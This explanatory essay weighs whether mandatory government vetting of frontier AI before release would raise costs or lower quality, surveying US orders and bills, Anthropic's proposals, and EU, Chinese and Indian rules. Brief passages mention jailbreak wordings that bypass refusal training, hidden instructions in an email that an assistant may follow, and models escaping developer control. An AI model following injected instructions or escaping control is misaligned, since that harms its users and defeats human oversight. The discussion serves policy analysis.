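# Would mandatory government vetting of AI before release raise costs or lower quality?

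## What vetting before release means, and where the law stands

Mandatory vetting of AI is a government check that a model must undergo before its developer can release it. The agency in charge can hold up the release or attach conditions to it. Most proposals target frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which come from a few companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. New medicines and airliner designs have gone through similar checks for decades, while developers have released websites, search engines and most other software without needing government approval.

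The White House resisted regulating AI until the spring of 2026. According to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), officials became alarmed in April, when Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because it could find and exploit security flaws in software. Opponents of vetting expect it to make AI more expensive, delay its release and lower its quality, and they cite the internet and search engines, which improved without anyone's permission. Supporters answer that frontier AI can cause large, irreversible harm. As of 5 December 2026, no US federal law requires vetting. China already requires it for AI services open to the public, the European Union regulates the largest models without requiring approval before release, and India is reportedly preparing a rule.

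### What counts as vetting

Several other arrangements resemble vetting, and news reports often confuse them. In voluntary testing, a government body examines a model with the developer's agreement, and the developer may release the model whatever the testers find. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, works this way. With published safety reports, the developer tests its own model and describes the results, without a government examiner. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to publish such reports along with their plans for managing catastrophic risks.

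In an outside audit, a private examiner checks, usually once a year, whether a company is following its own safety plan. Illinois has passed a bill, S.B. 315, with what Mondaq's *AI* (2026) describes as the first state requirement for annual independent audits of frontier models. An auditor can embarrass a company but ordinarily cannot stop it from releasing a model.

Emergency powers allow a government to stop a model, but unlike vetting, they don't make the developer wait for the government to finish a review. The developer can go ahead unless the government intervenes and can justify doing so. One example is the AI Kill Switch Act, proposed by Representative Ted Lieu. It would require companies to keep the technical means to shut their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents, according to Crowell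 & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Such a shutdown is a form of correction after release, which means dealing with faults once a product is in use, whether by patches, withdrawal, fines or lawsuits.

Release usually happens in steps. A developer may use a new model internally for weeks, then give it to chosen partners, then sell access to everyone. Some developers also publish the model's trained parameters, or weights. Nobody can recall copies of these open-weight models, so problems found after release are hard to correct. The American proposals place review at different steps, and the choice of step affects both what a review could prevent and how long customers would wait.

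### Quality and cost

Whether vetting would lower quality depends on what quality means. It can mean usefulness, which is how much a product helps the people who use it, or reliability, which is how consistently it works. Safety, or how little harm a product does, is separate from both. A model that reliably helps someone break into a hospital's computers is useful to that person but unsafe. A coding assistant that refuses every question about security is safer in one respect but much less useful to people who defend networks. The reviews under discussion in Washington are meant to detect dangerous abilities, so they directly concern safety. They would affect usefulness and reliability only indirectly, through the safeguards developers add and the time the review takes.

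Cost also divides into two kinds. Compliance cost is the money and staff time that a company spends to meet a rule, through tests, documents, audits and legal work. Delay cost is the value that the developer and its users lose because a product arrives later. The two can differ enormously. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model would earn its developer $10 million a day more than the model it replaces, and that a review takes $2 million in staff time and delays the launch by 30 days. The compliance cost is $2 million, but the developer also forgoes or postpones $300 million in sales. An annual audit that also costs $2 million might delay nothing. If the 30-day review runs alongside testing that the developer would have done anyway, its delay cost is zero too.

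### The United States: a voluntary system

Early in May 2026, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, compared the administration's plans for reviewing AI to drug approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A drug maker may not sell a new medicine until the FDA approves it, so the remark suggested that AI would need a licence. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, notes that the leaked draft expressly ruled out mandatory licensing and gave the government 90 days' access to frontier models before launch only if the developer agreed. Görgen also objects that the draft assigned the testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence service, whereas the FDA is a civilian scientific regulator.

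Some in the industry objected even to this. On 21 May, after invitations had gone out, President Trump postponed the signing because the order "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the investor David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, had each spoken to him in the hours before, according to Washington Post reporting that Görgen cites.

On 2 June, Trump signed a shorter version, Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The testing scheme in Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers can ask whether a model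 is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that will get early access.

The order provides for government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to *other trusted partners*. News reports commonly described the scheme as a government test of up to 30 days before public release, but the release to partners may come well before that. If the partners then spend several weeks with the model, the government's access may not delay the public launch at all. The order also sets no minimum period, so a developer that offered three days would comply. It has no pass mark and no provision for what happens if the testers find something alarming. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for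 new models.

CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that Sacks called the cut from 90 days to "up to" 30 a game changer because companies could now comply without delaying their releases. He added that the order was meant for models with a real step up in cyber ability, such as Mythos, and not for each new version of an existing model. That second point is Sacks's account of his discussions with the White House. Under the order, the NSA's classified threshold determines which models are covered, and outsiders cannot check it.

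A White House official told the press that the framework was ready by its deadline at the start of August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that it covers offensive hacking ability and that companies can choose whether to take part. It does not cover biological and chemical weapons, which appear in most of the bills before Congress. The government also has influence beyond the order. When Rep. Lieu presented his kill-switch bill that summer, his office pointed to recent White House clampdowns on advanced models from OpenAI and Anthropic over possible security risks.

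In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. The accord is also voluntary and consists largely of measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). It does not rule out later regulation, though Trump has encouraged "self-policing". Neither the accord nor the June order gives any official the power to delay a launch, so neither is mandatory vetting. A binding requirement would have to come from Congress.

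### The American AI Security Act

The American AI Security Act is the bill closest to Hassett's comparison. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, announced it on 18 September and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would write the detailed rules, and developers of covered models would have to give the NSA access to each model before its initial release, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

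The review would last 30 days, and the government could extend it by another 30. Only one extension is possible, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. If the government does not finish in time, the developer may deploy the model anyway. This differs greatly from drug approval, where a late decision keeps the product off the market. The rule protects developers from a slow or understaffed agency, but it also means an agency without enough testers would let models through unexamined.

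The sixty-day limit applies only to the review, and the wait could be longer because deployment would generally depend on the developer carrying out the NSA's recommendations. If the agency reported on the sixtieth day and asked for a safeguard that took two months to build, the launch would be delayed by four months in all. Such delays would be more common if the recommendations were demanding or if developers learned of problems only at the end of the review.

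Every "substantial modification" of a model already in use would also require a new review. AI companies revise their models often, so the number of reviews would depend heavily on how "substantial" is defined. A developer might face one or two reviews a year if the rules covered only large jumps in ability, but the 30-day clock could be running for much of the year if they covered each round of additional training.

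Gottheimer defends the compulsory part of the bill by arguing that private testing organisations lack the staff and security clearances to replace a government review. His argument is plausible for classified work on weapons and cyber operations, but weaker for other kinds of testing, where outside firms may have more experience than the NSA. The bill is now before the House committees on energy and commerce and on intelligence.

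### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

The FRONTIER Act would let developers decide whether to release a model. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. Its requirements increase with the size of the company. All developers of frontier models would publish a report on a new model's abilities and risks "before or when" they deploy it, so there is no waiting period. Large developers would also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the very largest would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, a federally licensed private assessor that can see unredacted records at any time.

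Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), these assessors would judge not only whether a developer had kept its promises but also whether it had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. This is close to how drug approval weighs benefit and risk. The assessors would report at least every six months, regardless of when models are released, and the developer would have 14 days to respond with the corrections it had made or planned. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, but could not block anything itself.

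Section 8 of the bill would let the Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The contribution must come through weapons assistance, unsupervised criminal conduct or escape from control. A provisional order could rest on a preliminary determination and would last at most 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the government would bear the burden of proof. Ordinary judicial review would begin only after a final order, so a provisional order could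 keep a model off the market for up to 45 days while the developer could go to court only on constitutional grounds. That is longer than the standard review in Gottheimer's bill, but Gottheimer's review would apply to every covered model, while section 8 would apply only to models the Secretary judged to present an imminent catastrophic risk.

Because the Secretary's power extends to internal use, it could cover a model that the developer never intended to sell, which a review tied to release would not. The section would also be the only authority that any federal official, including the President, could use to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed both bills as they stand, it would have to reconcile that clause with the NSA's power to set conditions on release.

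The FRONTIER Act is still changing. As introduced, it would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand. It would also widen incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Her office had not released the full text when Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) appeared ten days later. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

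Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress. Like the FRONTIER Act, it includes safety plans, public reports and outside evaluators, but it gives the government less power to stop a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could act against a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt it. The danger would have to be foreseeable and near, on a similar scale of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, lets the Secretary stop a model first and defend the decision afterwards. Requiring a judge's approval first makes a mistaken halt less likely, but it also makes it harder to halt a model in time.

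None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that have not passed by then. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate by Lau and colleagues' count. Those majorities fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto, and Trump has bristled at measures that might hinder the industry. In early December, AP found no clear consensus in Congress on what a final bill should contain.

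### The European Union, China and India

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, regulates developers of general-purpose models and allows for correction after release, but it does not require approval beforehand. All these developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also notify the European Commission, test their models (including by simulated attack), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them with fines began a year later. The Commission can also demand information, evaluate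 a model itself and, if necessary, require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

China does vet AI before release. Under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, this covers chatbots open to the general public, and the provider waits for the regulator to accept the filing before launch. Under a 2024 technical standard, the provider asks the model at least 1,000 questions from a prepared bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The listed risks include discrimination, breaches of privacy and content that violates "core socialist values". The measures exempt models that a company develops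 or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China. China's system shows that a large AI industry can operate under compulsory vetting, but it concentrates on what the public may read, whereas the American bills concentrate on hacking and weapons.

India's plan is at a much earlier stage. On 16 November 2026 the news site Akila News reported in Gujarati that the central government had proposed requiring security tests before the most powerful models are released. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology was expected to publish a consultation paper in December and allow about 60 days for comments. Regulators in banking, the stock market and telecommunications might add rules for their own sectors, and the government might introduce legislation in Parliament's budget session. The government has issued no final rules, and the report does not specify which models the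 tests would cover or whether a failed test would block a launch.

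## The case that vetting would raise costs and lower quality

Most of the detailed arguments against mandatory vetting in the United States come from think tanks that want light regulation of technology. The main authors are Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, and Neil Chilson, a former acting chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission who now heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute. They generally accept that frontier models pose real dangers, especially in hacking, but they object to making developers wait for the government's permission.

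### Permissionless innovation

Thierer (2023), in *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, describes two default attitudes a government can take towards a new technology. Under the precautionary principle, the maker of a new product must show that it is safe before selling it. Under permissionless innovation, the maker may launch the product freely, and the government steps in only when a problem appears. Thierer expects trial and error by companies and customers to produce better products than planning by officials.

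Thierer's evidence is the history of American communications. For most of the twentieth century, telephone and broadcasting companies worked under licences and price controls, and regulators often protected established firms from new rivals. He writes that "innovation" in telephones often meant a longer cord or a handset in another colour. Computing, by contrast, was "born free", so Steve Jobs and Bill Gates did not need a licence to launch a new computer or program.

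Thierer argues that in the 1990s Washington chose to treat the internet like computing. The Clinton administration opened it to commercial use. Congress passed the Telecommunications Act of 1996, whose Section 230 protects websites from liability for what their users post. In 1997 the White House published a framework for electronic commerce that called for the private sector to lead and governments to avoid unnecessary rules. By 2021 the digital economy contributed $2.41 trillion, or 10.3%, of US GDP, while Europe, with heavier rules, had few leading technology companies. The US industry grew very large under light regulation, but these figures don't show how much of the growth the regulation explains, because America also had a large single market and strong research universities.

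The doctrine does not promise to prevent all harm. Thierer concedes that the internet brought privacy and security problems that nobody has fully solved, but doubts that rules written in advance could have prevented them without stunting the technology. *Of course the government should regulate AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes an interview in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said more bluntly that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits.

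### The argument from the internet and search

David Sacks says, "Permissionless innovation is how America won the internet." Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that he wants the country to win in AI the same way, with targeted measures for particular risks.

In *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Londoño points out that no lawmaker or regulator thirty years ago expected the internet to support a huge retail trade and countless small businesses. An official reviewing early web products for safety would have had to weigh their risks without knowing most of their benefits.

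The argument about search engines began in the early 2010s, when critics accused Google of favouring its own services in search results and some proposed a "Federal Search Commission". Sheffield (2011) replied in *The Washington Times* that "glacial government" could not keep up with the pace of change in search. Google later made a similar argument against a group of competition bills in *The harmful consequences of Congress’s anti-tech bills*, warning of an "innovation by permission" requirement and of less relevant, less helpful versions of Search and Maps. Google was defending its own products against competition rules, so its warning is weak evidence about what a safety review would do.

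None of these writers sets out the whole argument in steps, but together their claims amount to the following:

1. Software improves mainly through many cheap releases, because users find faults and new uses that developers miss, and developers can correct the faults quickly. This is a factual claim about software.
2. The internet and search engines improved in this way without anyone's permission. This is a factual claim about history.
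3. A mandatory review adds money and time to every release it covers. This is also factual, though the amount depends on how the review works.
4. When each release costs more, developers make fewer of them and learn less from users. This is a factual prediction about how companies behave.
5. Frontier AI resembles the internet and search. It improves largely through use, and developers can correct its faults before they do great damage. This is an assumption about how far the earlier experience applies.
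6. AI under mandatory review would therefore be more expensive and worse than AI without it.

Opponents of vetting seldom defend at length the assumption that frontier models resemble products such as search engines, but their conclusion depends on it. If a frontier model gains most of its quality from training and testing inside the company, fewer public releases would harm it less than they would a search engine. If some of its faults cause irreversible harm, correcting them quickly offers less protection. The argument could also be partly right, since a review might make models less useful but safer.

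### How a review would affect releases

In a simple model, developers release less often when each release costs more. Suppose, with invented figures, that each day of a developer's work makes its product worth another $100,000 a day to customers, but only once the developer releases the improvement. If a release costs $200,000, the developer does best to release every two days, which minimizes the sum of launch costs and the value customers lose while waiting for finished improvements. If a review raises the cost of each release to $800,000, the best interval becomes four days. In general, the best interval is √(2K/g), where K is the cost of a release and g is the value that each day's work adds, so quadrupling the cost halves the number of releases. Customers then wait longer for improvements, and the developer gets their feedback half as often.

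The losses could grow over time. An essay in Lawfare argues that slower innovation now also slows later progress, because new products build on earlier ones.

How much of this applies to AI depends on which releases need a review. R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (Chilson and Thierer, 2023) says that companies ship and update AI systems weekly or even daily, and that many formal assessments would be out of date before they were finished. This objection is strong against a rule that covers every update but weaker against one that covers one or two major models a year, because the time needed to train such models already limits how often they appear.

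Delay also costs more when models have short lives. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a May 2026 essay in Chilson's newsletter, notes that AI models often stay on the market for only 10 to 15 months, whereas a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop. If a 60-day review delayed a model's launch by 60 days and its replacement still arrived on time, the model would lose 13% to 20% of its time on the market.

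Castro, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, compares AI vetting with safety reviews of new aircraft, which take five to nine years. No bill before Congress proposes anything close to that, but Thierer gives an example of how reviews can grow. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, federal agencies must assess the environmental effects of major projects. The first assessments were a few pages long, but they now average more than 600 pages, plus appendices, and take four and a half years. A legal deadline like the one in Gottheimer's bill would help guard against such growth, as long as Congress kept the deadline in place.

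### Why the opponents expect less safety too

Opponents argue that vetting would make AI less useful without making it safe. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, borrows a distinction between risk and uncertainty from an AEI colleague, Bronwyn Howell. Researchers can estimate how likely a drug is to cause harm because its chemical properties are fixed, but a language model receives such varied requests that nobody can list all the ways it might fail or assign a probability to each. Even developers with full access to their own models cannot eliminate hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. Lyons concludes that a government certificate could reduce some risks but would offer at most "a false sense of security".

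The distinction is strongest as an objection to promises that a model is safe in general. The American bills concern narrower questions, such as whether a model can help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. Testers can look for these abilities without predicting every possible failure, though they may still miss some abilities.

Delaying a release can also leave people exposed for longer, because hospitals and software companies can use a new model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said in a Politico newsletter, reposted by the advocacy group Encode, that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use models internally. A barrier to release, Toner said, would lengthen the period in which a company has a powerful model that outside experts cannot examine. Toner's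 objection applies to reviews triggered by public release, but not to section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, which also covers internal use.

Castro adds that foreign developers would keep releasing models despite an American review, some with open weights, so criminals could get similar abilities elsewhere while American companies bore the cost. Sacks made the same argument in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding, at roughly 40% lower cost. A month earlier, in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, Sacks had put America's lead at six to nine months and said "every month counts".

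A two-month review would use up a sizeable part of such a lead in products on sale. It would not necessarily slow the research behind them, because a developer can keep working on its next model during the review. China's vetting rules burden its companies at home but do not stop Americans from downloading the model weights they publish.

### Officials and blame

Opponents expect even competent, honest reviewers to be too cautious. The press and Congress can see the victims of a harmful product and know whom to blame for approving it, but the people who would have been helped by a good product that was delayed usually never find out. The essay in Chilson's newsletter calls these people the FDA's "invisible graveyard" and cites the heart drug propranolol, which the agency approved three years after it became available in Europe. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore ask for another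 test even when the expected harm from waiting exceeds the expected harm from approval.

Henry Miller and David Henderson, two Hoover Institution scholars, wrote in 2007 that regulators unfamiliar with a technology require unnecessary tests to protect themselves from blame. Ross Marchand of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance cites them in the Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026). He warns that an AI agency might block a medical service that could save many patients because the service might occasionally give bad advice.

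The incentive is real, but it may be weaker in AI than in medicine. Patients who would benefit from an unapproved drug are scattered and often don't know it exists, whereas the owner of a delayed frontier model is rich, well connected and aware of what the delay costs. In May, complaints from such people helped persuade Trump to postpone an order that would have created only voluntary testing. Gottheimer's deadline would also keep a nervous official from holding a model back by doing nothing, though the official could still recommend more safeguards than the danger warrants.

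### Large companies and fixed costs

Much of the cost of a review is fixed. A developer needs lawyers, documents and test staff whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so the cost per customer is higher for a small firm. Lyons argues that a licensing scheme would reduce the number of competitors and push the remaining firms to standardise their products to meet its requirements. Customers could then pay more and have less variety.

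This leads some opponents to suspect the motives of AI companies that ask for regulation. Lyons recalls that Altman called for federal licensing before the Senate in 2023. McGarry (2026), in *AI Geniuses Are Decidedly Not Policy And Economic Geniuses*, makes the same charge against Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the whole industry to be bound by safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. McGarry expects this to create a cartel. But an established company can gain from a rule and also be right about the danger, and large companies do not all want the same thing. By October 2026 Altman was asking for a "lighter touch".

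### Political use of the power to approve

Castro argues that once a company needs permission to release a model, technical decisions become political. He points to Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, which would have gone very differently if the government could have held up all of the company's commercial releases. According to a commentary from the James Madison Institute, when a developer needs only the government's approval to start earning revenue, an administration can demand concessions, beginning with reasonable ones and moving on to what a model may say.

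Vetting could lower quality even if officials never abused their power. Companies would have reason to spend money on pleasing Washington instead of improving their models. In Castro's words, they would "compete less on technical merit and more on regulatory positioning". Investors would also have to allow for the chance that a new administration would block a finished product.

Opponents of vetting can point to a real example from the summer of 2026, although it involved no formal licence. After Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using them, even those living in the United States. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, reports that Anthropic found the order so hard to apply that it shut the models down altogether. Anthropic had already tested them with government officials and,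 by its own account, received assurances that they were safe. The government relied on verbal evidence and published no expert evaluation. OpenAI also delayed GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request.

Fable returned several weeks later, after private negotiations, with new safeguards that limited its abilities and passed requests to weaker models more often. Government intervention had first taken the product away from customers and then made it less useful to them. It is hard to judge whether the intervention also made the product safer, because the government never explained what standard Fable had failed to meet.

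### Free speech

The last objection is that mandatory vetting may be an unconstitutional prior restraint, a rule requiring government permission before expression. American courts are far more hostile to such rules than to punishment afterwards for fraud or defamation. Castro regards AI models as information products, closer to publications than to medicines. He notes that even the narrow system of advance review for books by former national security officials has caused years of disputes over delays and cuts.

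A court ruling on search engines offers some support for this view. Search Engine Land's *Companies Ask Courts, Regulators To Restrain Google* cites *Search King v. Google*, a 2003 case in which a federal court treated search rankings as "subjective opinions" protected by the First Amendment. If an algorithm's ranking of websites is speech, a chatbot's answer may be speech too. Chilson and Thierer agree, writing that if "code is speech", algorithms are too.

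By contrast, Mark and Scher (2025), who favour restricting the release of dangerous models, argue in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the text people create with it, but not its weights. Even if it did protect the development or output of models, they expect courts to allow an approval system as an "administrative prior restraint". They consider secrecy rules for AI research a classic prior restraint, which the government can justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

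The law on whether vetting would unlawfully restrain speech is unsettled. In the 1990s a district court sided with an academic who challenged the licensing of encryption software on those grounds, but the case left no binding precedent. Much would depend on what reviewers examine, since a test for hacking ability is easier to defend than a test for misleading political answers. Thierer told Politico that a safety rule could probably avoid speech problems "along certain dimensions", but might run into them at some point. Mark and Scher also concede that administrative procedure may be too slow for AI, which supports opponents' argument that vetting would cause delays.

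### What the opponents would do instead

The opponents prefer correction after release, backed by voluntary testing. For example, Anthropic discovered the danger of Mythos in its own tests and let only a small group of companies, including Amazon and Google, use it to strengthen their defences. Lyons, who relies mainly on companies and courts, argues that reputation and commercial interest encourage such restraint, and that lawsuits over actual injuries would reinforce it and gradually produce industry standards. He admits that this would be "slower and messier" than licensing. Thierer adds consumer protection law, voluntary technical standards, and existing agencies' powers to recall defective products.

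The internet is an imperfect precedent for an AI industry subject to liability. Thierer calls Section 230 the linchpin of the growth of online platforms because it protected them from constant lawsuits. The platforms therefore developed without advance approval or full liability for what appeared on them. An AI industry that faced lawsuits for the harm its models do would work under stricter conditions than those Thierer credits with the internet's success.

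Chilson and Castro would give the government a larger role than Lyons would. Chilson supports voluntary tests before release because officials may know things about foreign adversaries and government computer systems that companies do not. Castro wants Congress to give CAISI more money to evaluate frontier models and develop safeguards for particular risks. He also wants to fix the underlying problem of insecure, outdated software in hospitals, utilities and other critical services. Another proposal, from the essay in Chilson's newsletter, is to give defenders early access to powerful models. None of these measures would let officials block a model's release if its developer ignored a bad test result.

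The opponents disagree most sharply about the voluntary system that Trump created in June. In *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics praised the order for rejecting mandatory licensing but warned that it could become licensing in practice. By 26 June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said that this had already happened, and that not even the administration knew what a company had to do to get approval.

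Londoño recommended voluntary CAISI testing in May, but in July he called for Congress to create a legal regime limited to significant risks. He does not say whether it should include the power to delay a release. He still considers drug-style approval a deeply flawed model for AI, but argues that the White House's informal pressure can be worse. Under a statutory process, officials would have to give public reasons tied to specific risks, companies could appeal, and Congress would define the agency's powers. Anthropic had none of these protections when it lost Fable. A statute would not remove politics entirely, and Londoño himself accuses the FDA of ordering extra drug reviews for political reasons.

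He returned to the subject in August, after reports that the White House would not publish its testing framework. In Cato Institute's *Cato's Londoño* (2026), he asked whether a company that received government approval despite making a false safety claim would remain liable for the damage. If courts treated a passed test as a defence, voluntary testing would weaken the lawsuits that Lyons and Thierer rely on to keep developers careful.

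## The case for vetting frontier AI, and for limiting its cost by design

Supporters of mandatory vetting argue that a frontier model could do some kinds of harm before anyone could patch it, though they accept that companies can patch most software faults after release. Many also concede that a badly designed check would be slow and expensive, and they have proposed several ways to limit the cost.

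### Why supporters would not wait for release

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made an early case for vetting frontier AI in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper's 24 authors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They described three problems that set frontier models apart from most other software.

One argument for vetting is that dangerous abilities can appear without warning. A model's overall performance improves smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but some skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have improved abruptly in several models. Some researchers dispute how real these jumps are. Abilities can also grow after release, when customers train a model further on their own data, connect it to tools such as search engines, or find better ways to question it. For example, users discovered that asking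 a model to reason step by step made it much better at solving problems.

Safeguards can also fail after release. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users have found wordings that bypass this training. Attackers can hide instructions in an email, and an AI assistant that reads it may follow them as if its owner had written them.

The remaining problem is that AI abilities spread. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train but far less to use, so many more people could misuse one than build one. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied, and within a week users had posted them on several websites in breach of the terms.

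The case for vetting models before release is strongest for open-weight models. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights, and a month later someone discovers that a little extra training makes the model good at designing pathogens. The developer cannot patch copies that others have already downloaded. If it had kept the weights and sold access through its own servers, it could have withdrawn the model, although anyone who had already obtained dangerous instructions would still have them.

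Unexpected abilities make a review less reliable too, because reviewers can miss what developers missed. Anderljung and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who says a company has to "deploy it to a million people" before it discovers some of the things a model can do. This supports the opponents' view that developers learn from release. In response, Anderljung and colleagues propose testing models before release, monitoring them afterwards, and repeating the assessment when new information arrives.

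Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest AI, where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and other rules looked inadequate. They did not ask for the models of 2023 to be licensed. They warned that hasty rules could become outdated, strengthen established companies and hold back AI safety research, and they suggested subsidies to help smaller developers comply.

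### The proposals of 2026

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) says he believes there is now enough evidence to justify regulation that goes beyond transparency. He explains that Anthropic previously asked only for transparency because, in 2023 and 2024, nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law would probably have created pointless work and missed the real risks. The hacking ability of Mythos Preview changed his mind. He now compares frontier models to aeroplanes and wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails to meet high safety standards.

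In a framework accompanying the essay, Anthropic (2026) limited the required tests to biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make those three dangers worse. Gottheimer's bill has a narrower list that omits loss of control and automated research.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained in 2026 that no existing law or current proposal required a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. A company can satisfy a disclosure law by publishing a weak plan and following it. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to requiring adequate practices, because its assessors would also judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

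On 30 November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), government agencies or licensed private firms would run the tests. Developers would remain liable for the harm they cause even if they complied with every rule. That would settle the question Londoño raised in August about whether passing a test could shield a company from lawsuits.

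The plan also includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a more capable model to help build its successors. That is at least as long as the review in Gottheimer's bill, but customers could buy the new model during the wait. The delay would instead slow progress on the next model. The rule would also cover the internal use that Toner worries about, which a check at public release does not.

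Anthropic has already accepted some delay. InfoCom reports that the company moved the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January to improve its security and alignment, and that it plans to try a 14-day wait of its own. That wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require.

The proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026). When Amodei published the June version, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted fresh accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. A wait that applies equally to everyone does tend to keep the leader ahead. Others think Amodei asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, responded to the November essay by calling for a ban on AI too powerful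 for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

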